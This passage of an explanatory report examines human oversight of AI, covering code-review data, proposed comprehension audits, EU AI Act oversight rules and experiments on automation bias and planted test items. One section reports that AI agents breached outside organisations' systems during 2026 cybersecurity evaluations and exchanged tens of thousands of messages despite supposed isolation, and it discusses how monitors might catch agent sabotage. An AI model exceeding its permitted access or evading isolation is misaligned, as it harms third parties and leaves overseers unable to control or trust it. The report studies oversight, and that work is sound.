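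They counted a merged pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For reviewed pull requests, they also measured people's line-specific comments per 1,000 lines changed, counting at most 20 per reviewer on each pull request. They treated 42 accounts separately because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, which suggests automation. The overall review rates in this table combine their figures for the three groups.

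| Measure | January–March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed, ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Reviewed, ordinary accounts, AI detected | – | 71.2% |
| Reviewed, high-volume accounts | 49.3% | 19.8% |
| Reviewed, all accounts | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | – | 1.44 |

The overall review rate fell by about eight percentage points, almost entirely because of the high-volume accounts, whose share of merged pull requests rose from about 5% to 15%. Among ordinary accounts, with and without AI, the rate hardly changed (77.5% and 77.1%). The drop for high-volume accounts is partly due to new repositories entering the data. In repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 43.6% of those accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

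The gap between AI-written and other pull requests disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. A few busy projects with little review of AI-written code may therefore explain the gap.

The fall in comments per line is larger, and Bodkin and colleagues see it as a sign of reduced attention. But pull requests also got longer. For those with no detected AI, the published totals imply that the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines to about 600, while comments on each fell by a quarter, from about 1.45 to 1.10. Longer pull requests therefore account for more than half of the decline in comments per line. This is only partly reassuring, because a longer change should take more attention to review, and reviewers commented less on each one.

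Comments are also a poor measure of understanding. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, as at the company in He's study. Someone who questions an agent at length while it works may understand the code well but leave no comment on GitHub.

The data on AI use are incomplete too. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026, but some tools leave no trace and some ways of merging code erase it. The group with no detected AI therefore probably includes a good deal of AI-written code, which could explain why comments declined there as well. Public projects may also differ from a company where agents write most of the code.

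### An oral examination for developers

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible:

1. The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the team. They may choose the work at random or because signs such as falling review rates worry them.
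2. The team gets short notice, so that its members cannot learn the material just for the meeting.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer. At least one person must be able to explain each important part.
4. The auditors grade the team's understanding. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team has made good the gap. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything.

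No one is required to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the industry can. Individuals are also not supposed to be punished for a failed audit, since fear would encourage them to hide what they do not know.

A fictional example in the paper, drafted by an AI model, shows how an audit could find a problem that ordinary review had missed. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes on the best one. The team leader says the software excludes test runs that end early. When the auditor asks to see the code that does this, a colleague finds that the software fills in the missing scores with typical values, so an unfinished run could win. Every pull request had been reviewed, and all the usual measures looked healthy.

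The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of the work would fail and auditors examine *n* pieces at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f* is 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance, but if *f* is 5%, they give a 68% chance and reaching 90% takes 45 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would occupy two auditors for three months and take about 150 hours of the company's staff time, not counting the work of setting up access.

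No AI company has tried this. A pilot could show whether two auditors agree on a grade, but if every team passed, the company would not know whether the teams understood their designs well or the examination was too easy. Understanding is also necessary but not sufficient for catching errors. A team could explain its design perfectly and still miss a fault in 10,000 lines of code, so the company would also need to measure what share of errors its teams catch.

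### Who noticed when agents went too far

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents provide rare evidence of how supervision worked when failures could affect outsiders.

In OpenAI's case, the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, four days after the disclosure and nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

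METR's review in August found that the evaluation's agents, about 1,200 in total, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files even though they were supposed to be isolated. No person could have read that much as it happened, so noticing in time would have required automated monitoring and someone to act on its alarms.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. At least three months passed between the first breach and the disclosure. The company may have detected the breaches before it disclosed them, so the delay in detection could have been shorter. The monitoring figures Anthropic published in September cover its internal platform in August and do not show whether the same monitors covered the earlier evaluations.

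Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training. Axios put the pause at two weeks. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators. Anthropic says its evaluators will come from several organisations, have access comparable to its internal risk teams', verify safety practices and report incidents. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's commitment includes testing whether staff understand what the agents have built.

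### Has supervision fallen behind?

This evidence could mean that supervision has not kept up with the volume of work. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, some researchers say they hardly read code, and an outside organisation disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. The evidence could also mean that these companies are learning to supervise on a new scale. They put automated checks on their agents' actions, investigated the incidents, published embarrassing findings and interrupted profitable work.

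The Hugging Face dates favour the first reading for July 2026, since a good response cannot make up for late detection. They are weak evidence about the months since, because the companies have since changed their practices. The disclosures also support the second reading less than they seem to, because a company can disclose only what somebody noticed. A firm with excellent monitoring and a firm that misses most incidents could publish equally short lists.

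Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* describes the oversight measures Anthropic wants AI companies to report: how much agent activity they monitor, how long review takes and how often they flag something. These would show whether review is getting slower, but they leave out the most important measure, the share of harmful actions that nobody flags.

Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would reliably reveal only common problems. If reviewers read 3,000 and found nothing serious, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. At 50 million transcripts a week, that rate would mean 50,000 serious cases.

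Planted tests would be more informative, as with code review and permission prompts. A company could instruct some agents to attempt harmless imitations of sabotage, then measure how many its staff and software catch and how quickly. It could also publish when each real incident began, when someone noticed it, and whether that person worked for the company. If catch rates held steady as the number of agents grew, and staff began to find incidents before outsiders did, the second reading would be right. Falling catch rates or longer delays would support the first.

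Outside evaluators could run these tests and report the results. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would hardly apply, because competitors can't learn how to train a better model from a catch rate. An attacker might learn of a weakness from it, but the evaluators could publish the overall rate and withhold the details of what got through.

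## The European Union's human-oversight rule and the measures that could meet it

AI companies largely decide how closely to supervise their own agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some other uses of AI, but the duty does not apply yet. The article also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so how much it protects people will depend on how companies and public bodies choose to meet it. Researchers have tested several possible measures, mostly in laboratories.

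### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which are either part of regulated products, such as medical devices, or intended for purposes that the Act lists, including hiring, education, essential services, policing, border control and the courts. Software development is not on the list, so most coding agents fall outside the rule.

The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

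- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Deployers have their own duties under Article 26, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and employers must tell staff before using such a system at work.

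These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A tool that ranks job applicants would normally have to comply in 2027, and software that reads mammograms in 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Companies had been waiting for those standards to learn how to show compliance.

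The amendment also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. The amended Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, keeps the stricter requirement for trained overseers.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies and raised two objections. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm, and it shifts blame from the people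 who chose the algorithm to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors.

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, later obtained results that support the first step. In its experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some worked with a system that discriminated and others with one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the professionals' own biases still affected them.

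In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also judged applicants individually, and discrimination is hard to see in a single case. If a system ranks a man slightly above a similar woman, the ranking may look reasonable. Only a count over hundreds of decisions would show that the system nearly always favours the man. The Allegheny hotline's technical fault likewise persisted while staff corrected individual scores.

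Supporters of Article 14 can reply that the rule demands capable overseers, not just any person. Its wording supports them, since it requires *effective* oversight by people with the competence and authority to override the system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions that the philosopher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of their own actions (not exhausted, for instance), and want to do the job properly. An employer who gives an untrained clerk 500 decisions a day would fail to meet at least two of these conditions.

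The reply is right about the text, but it doesn't explain how anyone would prove that an overseer is capable. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked for evidence of oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a much harder test, in which oversight is effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

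The requirement that overseers remain aware of automation bias is especially weak. Nearly all of the pilots in the simulated engine fire acted on the false message even though they knew they shouldn't. Teaching Skitka's students about automation errors reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

Green proposes requiring public bodies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and having the public review that justification. This is compatible with Article 14. If the technical standards required deployers to measure how many errors their overseers catch, the rule would answer much of his objection. Without such measurement, an organisation could formally comply even if its overseers caught almost no errors.

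Some failures also need an overseer who examines the system's combined results over days or weeks and can have it redesigned. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this role from correcting individual outputs. A bank could assign someone to it and give them the combined lending decisions for men and for women. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a fair system reduced discrimination more than the overseers did, so overseers' most useful power may be to have the system changed.

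### Two people checking the same lookalike

Article 14 contains a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on a recording with a database of photographs. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where they consider the requirement disproportionate. Article 26 also forbids police to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone if they base it solely on a match from recorded footage.

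Wrongful arrests in the United States show how a second check can fail. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Facial-recognition software had compared a blurry image from the shop's security video with a database and returned his old driving-licence photograph. The police showed a security contractor six photographs, including that one, and she picked Williams. She had not seen the theft and had only watched the same video, so her choice repeated the software's comparison and added no new evidence.

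A real eyewitness can make the same mistake. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Facial-recognition software had suggested her, and the victim then picked her photograph. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found that police had wrongfully arrested at least eight Americans after facial-recognition matches. That count is not enough to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran or how many mistaken arrests went unnoticed.

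The software searches for people who look like the culprit. If the culprit is not in the database, it may still return the most similar innocent person. A witness who then sees that person among five less similar faces has a good reason to pick them.

An invented example shows how much evidence is lost. Suppose the police think there is a 20% chance that their suspect is guilty, or odds of 1 to 4, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If the police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect would resemble the culprit only by chance, and witnesses might pick them 5% of the time. The witness's choice multiplies the odds by 14 (70 divided by 5), which raises the probability of guilt to 78%. If software chose the suspect because they resemble the culprit, witnesses might pick an innocent suspect 50% of the time. The same choice multiplies the odds by only 1.4,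 which raises the probability of guilt to 26%.

Survey researchers describe a related problem called dependent verification, in which a second person checks an answer while looking at the first person's. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, apply this idea to people who review AI suggestions. People save effort by accepting the existing answer, and they assume it follows some logic. Beck and colleagues also warn that when reviewers have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of their work.

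This matters for the two-person rule. If each verifier wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both accept only 4%. In general,

share of false matches that both accept = *q* × *r*

where *q* is the share that the first verifier accepts and *r* is the share of those that the second accepts too. If two faces are similar enough to fool the first verifier, they will often fool the second, so *r* may be far above 20%. If *r* is 80%, both verifiers accept 16% of false matches, and the second has prevented only a fifth of the first one's mistakes.

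The word "separately" in Article 14 should at least stop the second verifier from countersigning the first one's decision, but it does not clearly require them to use different evidence. A better second check would use information that is not in the photographs, such as where the suspect was at the time. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that merely followed a match, so they now need independent evidence. This slows the check and means that some correct matches will not lead to an arrest, but the check can then show that the software was wrong.

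### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can preserve some independence by recording their own opinion before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs, which they called cognitive forcing, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They recruited 260 people online to replace an ingredient in pictured meals to reduce the carbohydrates, and analysed the results from 199 of them. A simulated AI system made suggestions, some of which were wrong.

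One group of participants chose an ingredient before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second group had to wait for the suggestion, and a third had to click to see it. These three groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation or a measure of the AI's confidence. But they still over-relied on the AI, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than they helped others, so an organisation might see little benefit among the reviewers who need it most.

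The sessions averaged about 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would still think carefully after months of recording an opinion first, or would learn to enter a quick guess and wait for the answer.

People can still abandon an opinion they recorded before getting advice. The Swedish doctors and students in Hedman's experiment had already diagnosed the same eardrum pictures without help, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

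Some organisations already have staff make a judgement before they see the software's score or alert. Allegheny's call screeners make a recommendation before they run the risk tool, and the radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study saw an alert only after they had judged a mammogram to be clear. The screeners corrected some of the tool's errors, and the radiologists benefited from the alerts. Neither the Allegheny study nor PRAIM compared this order with the reverse, so it is unclear how much the order contributed to these results.

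The amount of extra work depends on what the AI is for. If a bank uses it to save its staff from reading loan applications, making them decide before they see its recommendation removes most of the saving. The German arrangement added little work because the radiologists were going to read the mammograms anyway and rarely saw an alert. An employer could also limit the extra work by having staff decide first only in a random sample of cases and in those where a mistake would be serious.

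### Explanations, or evidence to check

Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret a system's output. The evidence that explanations help overseers do this is poor, although they are the obvious measure. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations across many experiments, and Buçinca's participants relied too much on the AI when it explained its suggestions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right.

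Reviewers may do better with material that lets them check the answer themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were factually correct, some alone and others with an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied too much on the assistant when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only the search results and evidence it had found.

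This result may not hold for the many employees who have to finish a certain number of cases, because the researchers paid participants by the hour and encouraged them to value quality over quantity. Reading a source takes longer than reading a verdict, and a busy reviewer may read neither. Evidence also helps only if it comes from outside the system's own reasoning. Deloitte's report contained academic references, but readers had to look them up to discover that some did not exist.

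A lender could apply the result by having its staff read the payslips and repayment records behind a credit score before they see the score. This would also help staff notice when a calculation had left out something important, as the averaging in Australia's Robodebt scheme did.

### Making errors easier to correct

Reviewers may leave an error alone because correcting it takes work. Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 American crowdworkers. Each worker examined ten tables from company reports and judged whether a supposedly AI-generated figure for each company's greenhouse gas emissions was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. For half of the workers, rejecting a figure also meant finding and entering the right one.

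The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. The extra work of supplying a correction made workers accept more of the wrong figures, as the researchers had predicted, but also reject fewer of the right ones. These workers were 68% accurate overall, compared with 66% for the others, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

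Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose requiring a correction lowers the share of AI errors that reviewers catch from 60% to 57%, and the share of correct answers they wrongly override from 25% to 16%. These rates are invented but fit the accuracy figures in the experiment. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 95% of the time, reviewers would wrongly override about 86 fewer correct answers and miss one or two more AI errors. But if an AI error could kill a patient and a wrong override only leads to another test, the employer should still make rejection as easy as possible.

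Beck and colleagues propose having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects, so that nobody would save effort by accepting a wrong answer. The employer would pay for a second group and a handover, and the researchers did not test whether this improves the result.

The workers' attitudes mattered more than the rules of the task. Those who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Only 1,230 of the workers had completed the attitude survey. The relationship is also a correlation, so making people more sceptical might not make them more accurate. Still, the result suggests that an organisation should not choose its overseers only from the staff most enthusiastic about the software.

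Another way to reduce the effort is to choose which mistakes the AI makes. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), 78 experienced annotators marked videos for anonymisation. One group of 26 worked without AI, another used a restrained system that marked only fairly certain detections, and a third used a zealous system that marked anything plausible. Annotators using the zealous system finished sooner and missed less than those using the restrained one. This makes sense because a person can delete an unnecessary mark with a click but has to search the whole video for a missing one.

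When the researchers later removed everyone's access to the AI, the annotators who had used the restrained system showed signs of having learned worse habits. But staff at a busy clinic would soon ignore a less restrained system if it produced as many false alarms as the old mammography software did.

### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

If people check less because mistakes have few consequences for them, holding them responsible should make them check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a simulated cockpit. Students who knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But in an earlier experiment with professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they were accountable made no difference. The pilots who already felt responsible for how they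 used the automation checked it more often.

The difference may be that professional pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes, so a further instruction adds little. Lawyers expect this too, yet the threat of court sanctions has not stopped some of them from citing invented cases in their filings. In Beck's experiment, half of the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no clear effect either, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it.

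Accountability can also lead employees to hide mistakes, or to reject anything doubtful, if they expect punishment for approving a wrong answer. It works better when employees must explain their decisions than when they are punished for bad results. A short written reason for each serious decision takes a few minutes and gives a later reviewer something to check. If every routine case needs one, staff will probably start pasting in the same sentence.

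### Planted test items

None of these measures tells an organisation how many errors its staff catch. For that it needs cases where it already knows the right answer. Airport security has used such cases for many years, in a system called threat image projection:

1. As a real bag passes through the X-ray machine, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image on the screen.
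2. The security officer presses a button if they see a threat.
3. The software reveals that the threat was artificial, or that the officer has missed one. If the officer pressed the button and no artificial threat was present, they treat the bag as suspicious.
4. Managers use the results to see which officers and which kinds of threat need more training.

The artificial threats also address people's tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found the same effect in newly trained airport officers. People who keep finding nothing begin to answer "no" more readily.

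The size of this effect depends on the task. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that it nearly vanished when volunteers could take back their last answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty button presses rather than failures to see the target. Letting people undo a decision is an easy precaution. But in a harder search through simulated baggage, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that the effect persisted. People stayed more alert for rare targets after a short burst of images with many targets and immediate feedback.

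An employer who plants one wrong answer in every 100 cases may therefore get a useful measurement without making staff much more attentive. The volunteers who missed 30% of tools were searching for tools that appeared at that same rate. Short practice sessions with many errors may improve attention more, and a clinic or bank could hold them before a shift.

Measuring one person's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 95%. If they catch 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74–86%. Beck's crowdworkers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that speed, a reviewer could check 200 planted items in less than three hours, although harder cases such as loan applications would take much longer. An organisation that only needs the average for a whole department can divide the items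 among its staff.

The planted errors must resemble the real ones. Beck's workers rejected 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or a wrong digit, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of figures that were wrong under the definitions in their instructions. An employer that planted only typing errors would conclude that its reviewers caught four errors in five, even if they missed most of the errors that required understanding to detect. Employers should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error, and draw the planted errors from past failures where possible.

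Planted items also test only one step of a process. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover American officials had smuggled mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. By then, American airports had been using artificial threat images for years. The attempts tested body searches and scanners as well as X-ray images of bags, so good scores at spotting the artificial images would have been poor evidence that the whole checkpoint worked. For the same reason, the failures do not show that the images were useless.

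Planting errors is also riskier in most workplaces than in an airport, where the artificial image of a gun disappears from the screen. A false diagnosis could reach a patient's record, so the software has to withdraw each planted error as soon as the reviewer has answered. As with tests of permission prompts, staff should know about the tests and how managers will use the results.

### Three months of oversight as a job

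Hour-long experiments cannot show what overseeing AI every week is like. In Faas and colleagues' 2025 workshops, the 12 participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer where the AI was weak.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a later and longer study, followed eight tutors at a German university for three months. A chatbot helped 159 students with their statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the chatbot's behaviour. If every student had one conversation a week, the tutors would have read at least a quarter of the conversations.

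The tutors had enough freedom and a mostly tolerable workload. But they found the task repetitive, felt isolated from the students and from one another, and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For the last weeks, the researchers added six features to the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples with colleagues gave them a sense of community.

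No feature removed their doubt about whether the work mattered. The doubt was reasonable, because the team used their comments only once to update the chatbot. The lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before they affected students. Better software could not solve this problem, but an employer can by telling reviewers what happened after they reported an error. This takes little effort and would also help reviewers learn which errors are real.

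The study was small, and the researchers did not measure how many of the chatbot's errors the tutors caught. People may enjoy a task more and still do it badly. Tutors could catch fewer errors with the filter if they used it to choose interesting conversations and the serious errors were in the dull ones. An organisation that offers such a filter should also assign some conversations at random.

### What has been tested at work, and what it costs

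Only some of this evidence comes from people doing their ordinary jobs. Even where an organisation uses a measure every day, researchers have rarely compared it with the alternative.

| Measure | Tested at work or in a laboratory? | Cost in time | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check with new evidence | Adopted by police in Detroit, effect unknown | High, since someone must investigate | May frustrate investigators with a correct match |
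| Deciding first | Online experiment; in use in Allegheny and German clinics, but not compared with the reverse order | High if staff would otherwise skip the task | Participants disliked it |
| Explanations | Mostly laboratory and online experiments | Low to moderate | Usually easy to introduce, but can encourage over-reliance |
| Evidence without a verdict | Experiments with paid fact-checkers | Moderate, since staff must read it | Not yet known for ordinary workplaces |
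| Easier correction | Online experiment; study of experienced annotators | Can save time | Probably good, unless false alarms multiply |
| Accountability | Flight simulations; court sanctions without a comparison group | A few minutes per written reason | Poor if staff expect punishment |
| Planted test items | Routine in airports; rare-target research mostly in laboratories | Under three hours per 200 short items | Depends on how managers use the results |
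| Better oversight software | Three months with eight tutors, catch rate not measured | Low for staff, but someone must build it | Tutors valued two of the features |

Planted items are the best place to start, because they can show whether the other measures work. A bank that has to comply in December 2027 could plant wrong credit recommendations for a month and record how often staff catch them and how often staff wrongly override correct ones. It could then ask a randomly chosen half of its staff to decide before they see the AI's answer, and compare the two groups. If that half caught enough additional errors to justify the extra time, the bank could ask all staff to work this way. If not, it could try showing staff the evidence first, having them practise regularly without the AI, or using automated checks to handle routine approvals so that staff have more time for difficult cases.

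The results would also be more useful for regulators to inspect than an organisational chart. Article 14 does not require a bank to collect them, but the technical standards are unfinished and could include such a requirement. Smaller deployers might struggle to design good tests, so the provider could supply a set of realistic errors with each system and update it when customers report new ones. An outside body should choose some of the errors, because a provider has little reason to include those that make its product look dangerous.
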